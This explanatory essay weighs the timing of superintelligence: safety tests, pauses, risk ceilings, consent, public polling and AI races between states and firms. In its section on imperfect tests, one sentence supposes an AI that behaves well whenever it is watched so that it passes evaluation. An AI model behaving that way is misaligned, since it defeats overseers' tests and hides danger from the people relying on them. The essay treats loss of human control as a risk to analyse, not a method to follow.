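Building after a pass and holding after a failure is worth 0.655 × 3.06 + 0.345 × 1 = 2.35. This imperfect test is worth 0.90, two-thirds as much as perfect foresight. If each year of delay reduced the value of everything that followed by 2.5 percent, waiting up to 19 years for such a test would be worthwhile.

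The whole gain from testing comes from not building after a failed test. A company that builds whatever the result gets 1.45, the same as without a test, and wastes what it spent on testing. If it goes ahead after half of all failures, the policy is worth 1.90. The pressure to go ahead will be strongest after a failure, because by then the company has spent its money and promised customers a product. Setting a rule in advance for what happens after a failure is therefore as important as the quality of the test.

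A company can also ignore failures less openly, by repeating a test until the system passes. If errors are independent across attempts and the company allows five attempts, nearly every good system will pass, but so will 67 percent of bad ones. This policy is worth about 1.89. If the company requires two passes out of two, it rejects more good systems but accepts only 4 percent of bad ones, and the value rises to 2.40. Requiring three passes out of three lowers the value to 2.30 because the company rejects too many good systems.

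The test's value also depends on which bad systems it catches. Suppose it still catches 80 percent of the systems that would lead to extinction but none of those that would lead to the worst ending, perhaps because an AI that wanted to hurt people would behave well whenever it was watched. The test's value would then fall from 0.90 to 0.09, even though the one additional kind of system it misses has a probability of only 1 percent.

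### Repeated tests

Bostrom adds repeated tests to his model of the pause. When the system first exists, the planner thinks its risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, each equally likely. A new test follows each time safety work cuts the system's risk by a further 20 percent, and riskier systems fail more often. After each result, the planner updates the probability of each risk level and decides whether to launch or keep working on safety.

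When the planner can run tests, the best policy has no fixed date. In one scenario, where the system already exists at the start, a planner without tests would always wait 6.3 years. With tests, the average wait is 1.6 years for a system that starts at 1 percent risk and 6.1 years for one that starts at 99 percent.

Tests can make the launch earlier and riskier. In this scenario they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The planner accepts the higher risk because fewer people die while good systems go unused. In another scenario, where safety work progresses more slowly after the first 1.3 years, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. Tests increase Bostrom's measure of value by about 3 percent in the first scenario and 3.6 percent in the second.

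These gains look small next to the worked tree's increase from 1.45 to 2.35. Bostrom attributes their size partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. His planner also still aims to launch eventually, whereas the test in the worked tree can lead to a permanent and fairly comfortable Hold. The value of testing therefore depends on whether people have an acceptable alternative after a failure.

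### State risk and step risk

In these models, the AI is harmless until launch, but a real system can do damage while its developers are still improving it. In 2014, Bostrom distinguished *state risk*, which grows with the time spent in a condition, from *step risk*, which comes with each advance, however quickly it is made. The longer people use a system, the more chances it has to misbehave, which is a state risk, while training a stronger system with unknown properties is a step risk.

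In an invented example, AI has to advance through ten stages. Each advance carries a hazard of 0.01 (the step risk), and each month with a model in use carries a hazard of 0.005 (the state risk). A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, the ten stages take 20 months, so the total hazard is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and the probability is 18 percent. At half speed, they take 40 months. The total state risk doubles to 0.20, the total step risk stays at 0.10, and the probability rises to 26 percent.

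Slowing down is harmful here unless the extra 20 months of research cut the average danger of each stage and month by at least a third. Advocates of pacing generally assume the research would do more than this, and critics often assume it would do almost nothing.

State risk is also why faster technological growth could make humanity safer. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a 2026 result by Trammell and Aschenbrenner that faster development can lower total risk when staying at the current level of technology is dangerous. An earlier paper by Aschenbrenner, which Bostrom summarises, describes a "time of perils" in which humanity can build weapons that could end civilisation but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. If the annual hazard during this period is 1 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 39 percent over 50 years and 22 percent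 over 25.

The argument is sound for dangers that growth helps people escape. It is weaker for AI, where much of the danger may come from the advances themselves. As Gan notes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also treat technology as a single thing that speeds up or slows down. A government may be able to speed up safety research while slowing capability research, which could be better than changing the speed of both.

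### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan applies the two promises of pacing to the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. At any moment its hazard is

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

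where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger. Both hazards rise steeply as AI becomes more capable.

At full speed, development takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, with three-quarters of the total hazard in the last three months. The first promise limits the hazard to 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three leading companies. The second is that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months later than at full speed, so development can take at most 30 months.

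Both promises can be kept only if safety research is productive enough. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times. Under the paper's main assumptions, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety, so reaching the ceiling takes at least about 17 months. If research were half as productive, the minimum would be about 34 months and no policy could keep both promises. The regulator would then have to allow at least four more months of delay or raise the ceiling to at least 0.082 a month.

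Gan proposes learning first and then developing. For a year, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't advance capability. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the full-speed path using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety.

Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the main scenario assumes. At that level, the policy's probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. This comparison somewhat understates the policy's advantage, since full speed would be even more dangerous if research were less productive.

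Under the policy, customers receive nothing until development ends in month 30, so they lose all of the value they would get from AI services over the first two years and 13 percent of it over five years. A version with 7.5 months of learning gives up 4.1 percent of the five-year value if research is as productive as in the main scenario.

#### Where the numbers come from

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
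| 75% risk at full speed, 18 months of development, a lead of about a year, three companies | Judgements by the AI Futures Project |
| 40% risk under a system where outside assessors limit the danger | Judgement by the AI Futures Project |
| Equal state and step hazard at full speed, computing power that doubles every six months | Gan's assumptions |
| A month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard | Calculated to match the 40% figure |

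The last row is the weakest. Gan gets it by treating the system of outside assessors as a 12-month pause at the start and working out how productive safety research must be for that pause to cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The result depends on two guesses about risk and on the questionable step of treating assessors as a pause, rather than on measurements of what safety researchers have achieved.

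Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger, including 25 percent from one group of forecasters and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. If full speed carried a 25 percent risk and nothing else changed, the learn-first policy would cut it to a little under 2 percent. That is a reduction of about 23 percentage points instead of 67, with the same loss of services.

The model also assumes that computing power keeps growing under any rule. A company with no income from customers for 30 months would struggle to quadruple its computing power every year, and without that growth it couldn't repeat the full-speed path so cheaply. Somebody else would have to pay for the growth, and the 13 percent leaves out any harm this does to the economy.

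A less drastic option is to shift computing power from customers to safety work without delaying development. In the same scenario, Gan finds that this can cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. Customers lose about two months' worth of services. Most of the extra safety work should come early, because knowledge gained early protects against all the dangers that follow.

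#### Early and late pauses

Gan's policy pauses at the beginning, while Bostrom's does so at the end. This is partly because Bostrom expects research to become far more productive once the final system exists, whereas Gan's main scenario keeps research productivity constant.

They also differ on how dangerous it is to have the system. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start adds only about 0.018 to the total hazard. At the end of the full-speed path, state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month, so a one-month pause then would carry a risk of over 40 percent. By contrast, Bostrom's planner can keep the finished system for over a year at no extra risk.

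The best time to pause therefore depends on whether researchers can study a very capable system without letting it do harm. If they can, a late pause is much more productive. Otherwise, the most important safety work has to happen before anyone builds the system. Gan's figure for the end of development describes a model in operation, so it is probably too high for a system that a laboratory has withdrawn from use. But researchers would have to run the system to learn much from it, so some of the danger would remain.

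#### Speed limits that respond to evidence

A fixed pause follows a set date whatever the level of danger, while a ceiling on danger slows development only when assessors judge the risk too high. The ceiling's main practical weakness is that assessors have to estimate a monthly probability of catastrophe, which is much harder to observe than how a company uses its computers.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a related rule, a speed limit that changes as people learn about a technology. According to Gan, they show that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about the danger. People may learn about AI mainly by using it or mainly by waiting and studying it, and a rule designed for one of these could do badly if the other is true. A regulator who uses the speed limit doesn't have to know which is true, but is choosing by the worst case, so the usual objections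 to maximin apply.

### When delay backfires

A delay that looks good in a model can still do harm when real institutions carry it out. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. Most directly, the pause could add months of state risk while producing little safety. For example, regulators might require expensive paperwork that takes researchers away from useful work, or exempt military projects, which could shift development towards weapons and away from public oversight.

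If a pause comes long before AI is dangerous and nothing bad happens, the public may refuse a second one later, when it would be far more useful. In Bostrom's scenario, if only one 1.3-year pause is politically possible, using it too early would remove about 6 percent of the risk instead of 48 percent.

Chips and algorithms may keep improving while companies are forbidden to train stronger models. If computing power keeps doubling every six months, companies will have 16 times as much after a two-year pause. They could then leap suddenly to stronger models, with less time to learn from intermediate ones. In Gan's model, the same growth makes the pause practical, because the laboratory returns to its old path and spends the extra computing power on safety. A pause therefore needs rules for how fast development may go afterwards.

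The most serious long-term dangers are that a pause never ends or that the powers needed to enforce it lead to tyranny. The worked tree shows how likely these outcomes would have to be to outweigh the benefits of pausing. Suppose a pause makes possible the more careful Build described earlier, worth 1.95 instead of 1.45, but might become permanent and leave humanity with an ordinary future. The pause is worthwhile unless the chance of it becoming permanent is above about 53 percent. If flourishing is worth 35 instead of 10, the limit falls to about 24 percent, because a permanent pause would then mean losing much more.

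A far smaller probability of tyranny would erase the benefit of pausing. If enforcing the pause shifted just half a percentage point of probability from extinction to tyranny, the worst ending, it would cancel the whole gain of 0.50. Supporters of a pause therefore have to consider how it would be enforced as well as how much research it would allow.

Bostrom compares how three kinds of pause might end. A leading company can use its lead for extra safety work, and that pause ends when a competitor catches up, though current leads last only a few months. A government moratorium can outlast its purpose, especially if it grows out of a movement opposed to superintelligence in principle. A strictly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

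Setting an end date for the pause reduces this danger, but development may then resume before the system is safe. Making the end depend on passing a test avoids that problem, but if the standard is impossible to meet, the pause becomes a ban. A compromise is to require a fresh decision at fixed intervals, with the latest test results published beforehand. Even then, a series of short postponements can continue indefinitely because each one seems reasonable. Bostrom compares people who keep postponing a launch to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water each time.

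## Choosing for other people and against rivals

Anyone who launches a superintelligence, or stops others from launching one, decides for eight billion people. The calculations so far give the decision-maker one set of values and one attitude to risk. People differ in both, and very few will take part in the decision. The company or government that decides will also have rivals, who may launch a superintelligence even if it waits.

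### Consent to a shared risk

A risk below the break-even level makes a gamble good on average, but it doesn't give anyone the right to take that gamble with other people's lives. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery supports his critics on this point. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably add years to the patient's life. A company that launches a superintelligence imposes the risk on everybody, including people who would have refused. On this argument, imposing a 10 percent risk of extinction is wrong however large the benefit, because the people at risk never agreed to it.

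The reply is that nobody agreed to the deaths that occur while we wait either, and some people with fatal diseases would surely choose the gamble. A government that bans superintelligence overrides their wishes, just as a company that launches it does to people who would rather wait.

Opponents of building can answer that letting a disease take its course is different from killing someone. This is a good defence of a company that decides not to build, but a weaker defence of a ban, which uses force to stop other people from developing a possible cure. But patients don't normally have a right to a treatment that might kill their neighbours, as superintelligence might. The sick therefore have a strong claim that others should work quickly to make the technology safe, and a much weaker claim that everyone should share the risk before it is.

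Consent can't mean that every person agrees, because someone among eight billion people would refuse any proposal, and the rule would always favour whichever option counts as doing nothing. Societies don't require unanimous consent for smaller risks. Nobody asks each person living under a flight path for consent, but the danger to them is tiny, most of them can benefit from air travel, and they can vote out the government that regulates it. An extinction risk of several percent is much larger, and most people can't vote in the countries where the leading AI companies are based.

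A majority vote is a more practical standard, but it lets 51 percent of voters risk the lives of the other 49 percent and of all children. The informal web page *Should we build ASI* describes a global majority vote on whether to build artificial superintelligence, given a 90 percent chance of utopia and a 10 percent chance of extinction. To vote sensibly, people would have to know whether a no vote means never building it or building it later at a lower risk.

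We could also ask what each person *would* accept if they understood the odds and considered only their own interests. Bostrom's calculations come closest to this standard. The standard helps identify who has reason to object, but meeting it doesn't mean that people have actually agreed.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes this proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Current company practice can fall far short of this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of zero for public consultation because the reviewers found no evidence that it had asked people what level of risk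 they would accept.

### Who gains from an early launch

The best launch date for one person can be terrible for another. Bostrom points out that old and sick people may die before a later launch, while people who are poor or miserable have less to lose if an early launch fails. Healthy, comfortable young people have more reason to wait.

We can see how much these interests differ by putting different life expectancies into his basic timing formula. Suppose the risk of a launch starts at 50 percent and safety research reduces it by 10 percent a year.

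| Years of life left without superintelligence | Launch once risk is below | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | None |
| 20 | 32% | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |

If everyone waits 12.7 years, the person with 60 years left gains about 300 years of life expectancy compared with an immediate launch, while the person with five years left loses about 600, mainly because they will probably die before the launch. The formula assumes a constant death rate, so it probably understates how long healthy young people should wait.

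Bostrom then concludes that a *prioritarian* view, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, favours an earlier launch than a view that weights everyone equally. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations, which might be expected to prefer delay.

The conclusion depends on who counts as worse off. Some people think about 70 years makes a full life, so the old have already had their share and the young have the stronger claim. On that view, the best launch date is considerably later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it today. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent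 health. The study is good evidence that old people value more life, but it doesn't show that an 80-year-old's claim to another thousand years is as strong as a child's claim to reach adulthood.

Bostrom judges who is worse off by their prospects if nobody launches. Judging by how lives turn out could lead to the opposite conclusion. If a launch fails, a three-year-old dies having had far less life than any 80-year-old, so priority for the worst off becomes a reason to avoid failed launches.

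His argument also requires the benefits to reach the poor, but the paper doesn't cover most questions about how countries and people would share them. A poor person who never gets the new medicine still bears the full risk of extinction, for little or no gain. An early launch for the sake of the poor is therefore hard to defend without a credible plan to give them the treatments.

### A few leaders deciding for the species

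Growiec and Prettner warn that a few political leaders and company heads will probably make the decision. They think these people's public appearances and careers suggest exceptionally little aversion to existential risk, and that competition may push them to accept more risk. In the model of 30 percent growth after an AI takeover, with Jones's value of life, a leader with θ = 1 would accept up to a 59 percent risk of extinction, while a citizen with θ = 1.5 would accept only 16 percent. If the real risk were 30 percent, the leader would go ahead against the citizen's wishes.

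Public appearances are weak evidence of how someone would act with everyone's life at stake. But even leaders who aren't reckless could launch a dangerous system. Suppose ten companies each have a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging its system safe and launching it. The chance that at least one of them launches is about 65 percent.

Growiec and Prettner also warn against treating extinction as many separate deaths, because separate deaths leave survivors who can replace the dead. If each person in a population has a 10 percent chance of dying young, the population could easily be thriving after 20 generations. If each generation instead has a 10 percent chance of dying out entirely, the population has only a 12 percent chance of still existing by then. Growiec and Prettner cite research suggesting that evolution should therefore have made us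 more averse to shared risks than to equally large separate ones. If so, we can't use the risks people take with their own lives to work out how much risk humanity should accept.

They suggest representing this extra aversion to extinction by a higher discount rate. That is a strange choice, because a higher rate makes a planner more willing to accept certain extinction in a century or two.

### What the public would accept

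Polls can show whether leaders' attitudes resemble the public's, though they can't supply the public's consent. In September 2026 the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one.

The respondents also chose between two positions on AI development, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. Some 48 percent said that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent said developers should continue because advanced AI could bring important benefits. At least one person in seven must therefore have seen a moderate or greater risk without choosing a pause. The question has no natural answer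 for someone who fears the risks but thinks today's AI isn't good enough.

According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Russian state media report on the same poll, 43 percent of respondents would accept the United States falling behind other countries if safer AI required it, while 37 percent would take risks to keep the lead.

Support for caution looks stronger when the question doesn't mention a downside. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll, which Roussel and colleagues cite, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 percent support independent safety standards for AI companies and 73 percent are concerned about a threat to human survival. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that in February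 2026, 63 percent told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent that it was advancing too slowly.

Few of these people seem to want AI abolished. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5 percent rejected the statement that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. AI also matters little in elections. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues.

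None of these questions measures the highest probability of catastrophe that people would accept. "Moderate risk" could mean 2 percent to one person and 30 percent to another. A useful survey would state the probability, the benefits and what happens if nobody builds advanced AI, and would vary the probability between groups.

Such a survey would also have to check what people already know. The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts them as aware of the danger from AI only if AI is on their list. This avoids suggesting the answer, though someone can name AI without understanding how it could kill everyone. In the Politico poll, 26 percent thought company executives' warnings were a marketing strategy, and they might answer differently if they believed the warnings.

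### When a rival may build anyway

Even if a government's citizens want it to hold off on building advanced AI, it can't guarantee an ordinary future when another country may build it. A variant of the worked decision tree shows how this changes the choice. The probabilities of flourishing and of an ordinary future stay the same, but the worst outcome is more likely, and it is most likely if the rival builds.

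| Who builds | Chance of worst ending | Chance of extinction or loss of control | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| The government | 2% | 33% | 0.45 |
| Its rival | 3% | 32% | −0.55 |

Without a rival, the government would hold back, because holding back is worth 1 and building is worth 0.45. Suppose that if it holds back, the rival builds with probability q, and that building first would forestall the rival. Holding back is then worth 1 − 1.55q, which is better than building only while q is below about 35 percent. At 40 percent, the government should build, even though it prefers an ordinary future to building and the rival is more likely than not to hold back.

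This assumes that building first always stops the rival. If both build and each wins half the time, the values for the government are:

| | Rival holds | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds | 1 | −0.55 |
| Government builds | 0.45 | −0.05 |

The government should now hold unless the rival's chance of building is above about 52 percent. If the rival has the same fears about the government, both sides holding and both sides racing are each stable, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Each prefers that both hold, but each will race if it expects the other to.

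The situation is worse if each side thinks its own system is safer. Suppose each puts the chance of the worst ending from its own system at 1 percent, as in the original worked tree. If the other side holds, building is worth 1.45 and holding is worth 1. If the other side builds, building is worth 0.45 and holding is worth −0.55. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, because each side does better by building whatever the other does, but both then get 0.45 when they could have had 1 by holding.

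The values in the two games differ only because each side's fear of *its own* system changes by one percentage point. Fear of the rival's system instead makes racing more attractive. A shared fear of catastrophe therefore supports a mutual halt only if each side believes its own system could also cause the catastrophe.

If the government's fear of the worst outcome is even stronger, it may not need to trust its rival to stay out. If racing makes both sides careless enough to raise the chance of that outcome by more than half a percentage point, whoever wins, the government does better to stay out even when the rival builds.

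### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues study this problem with two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard. Each can pause to make its system as safe as possible, or race, which gives it a speed advantage but a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, and C can be much larger than 1.

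Let ℓ be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let σ measure uncertainty about the technology. If the other state pauses, a state should also pause when

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))ℓ − 1

If the other state races, it should pause only when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)ℓ − 1

These conditions produce four *strategic worlds*. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both may pause or both may race, depending on what each expects. In Subversion, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause. Putting numbers into the formulas for a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) gives these ranges for C:

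| Chances in an equal race | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 88–12 | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Evenly matched states depend most on trust. More uncertainty makes restraint easier, because speed gives less assurance of winning. If σ doubles, evenly matched states need C to exceed only about 2.2 for Safe Harmony. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes restraint easier.

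In this model, someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as winning is good should pause whatever the gap. But the model makes pausing unusually attractive, because a state that pauses can still win, and its system then carries no risk. If both pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, safely and without any loss from delay. The result therefore supports putting safety before speed more clearly than it supports a long ban. The model also leaves out cheating and gives each state only one decision.

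Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite public warnings, the safety declaration that 28 countries signed at a 2023 summit in Britain, and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024. Trump's more recent promise never to stifle AI suggests that a key leader either fears catastrophe less or cares more about winning.

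Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. When a catastrophe would hurt both sides, the harm cancels out of their decisions about when to act. Tan finds a "suicide region" where rational competitors deploy AI even though they expect a loss, and this region grows as the danger increases.

The worked tree shows why these conclusions differ. Suppose the worst ending becomes one percentage point more likely whoever builds, so the government's system is worth −0.55 and the rival's −1.55. If the rival is certain to build and the government can forestall it, building first still gains 1, so the extra danger makes no difference. But if the rival might hold back, the government should now build only if the chance that the rival builds is above 61 percent, up from 35 percent. Greater danger encourages restraint only while each side thinks the other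 may also hold back.

### Races between companies

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar trap among companies. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

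A simple contest, invented for illustration, shows how a profit-seeking firm can do this. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort that all firms put into speed. If it wins, the chance of catastrophe equals the fraction of its own effort that it put into speed. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, while a catastrophe is worth −1 to every firm.

| Firms | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value for each firm | Value for a firm that drops out |
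|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

With five firms, each would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0. But a firm that drops out alone still faces the catastrophe and loses its chance of the prize, so all five continue. The last column assumes that the other firms don't change their plans.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical market size. A regulator that does not know which is true could therefore increase the danger by restricting computing power.

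### "If we do not, someone worse will"

People inside the race often give this reason for taking part. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Elon Musk has indicated he joined because he believed superintelligence would happen even without him. The variant of the worked tree shows how much someone making this argument has to assume.

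| Assumption | Build if the rival's chance of building is above |
|---|---|
| Building first always stops the rival, whose system is worth −0.55 | 35% |
| Building first stops the rival only half the time | 52% |
| Haste raises the government's own chance of the worst ending to 2.5% | 68% |
| The rival's system is only slightly worse (0.35) | 85% |
| The rival's system is just as good (0.45) | Never |

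The last row shows that "someone else will" isn't enough to justify building. If the rival would do no worse, a government loses nothing by holding off, and it keeps the chance that nobody builds. A rival is a reason to build only if it is less careful or is likely to do something terrible with an AI it controls. Fear of authoritarian rule is a reason of the second kind. It doesn't apply to futures in which the AI escapes control, where the builder's political system may make little difference.

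The assumptions can also fail together. If building first stops the rival only half the time and haste raises the government's chance of the worst ending to 2.5 percent, the rival's chance of building has to be above 81 percent.

That chance must be an estimate of what the rival would do *if the government held back*. Suppose it is 30 percent in that case but 80 percent if the government races. Officials who watch the rival during a race will see behaviour that fits the 80 percent estimate and may conclude that they have no choice, although on the original assumptions they should hold back. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the United States could make this mistake. In their view, China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and an American race could provoke it. On the other side, Roussel and colleagues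 mention a critic of a moratorium who cites Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. A Chinese company's plan is some evidence that China would continue, but it doesn't show how the Chinese government would respond to American restraint.

Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race could cause a war before anyone wins the race. States can't measure AI capabilities as easily as they can count missiles, so each may overestimate its own strength. A government may also be quick to strike in a crisis if it fears that AI will soon let a rival find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. The variant tree leaves out this danger, which would make racing even worse.

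The argument also assumes that building is the only way to deal with the rival. If an imperfect agreement cut the rival's chance of building from 60 to 30 percent, the value of holding would rise from 0.07 to about 0.54, above the 0.45 from building. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were level, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle. He warns that such agreements give each side a reason to cheat, and may drive the work into secret programmes or to less scrupulous developers.

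About four-fifths of humanity lives in neither the United States nor China. These people would share in a catastrophe but wouldn't be citizens of whichever country won. Someone in Nigeria or Brazil may reasonably care less about which government builds advanced AI first than about whether either builds it before it is safe. Even when the argument from rivals holds for the two governments, it is no reason to leave everyone else out of the negotiations.
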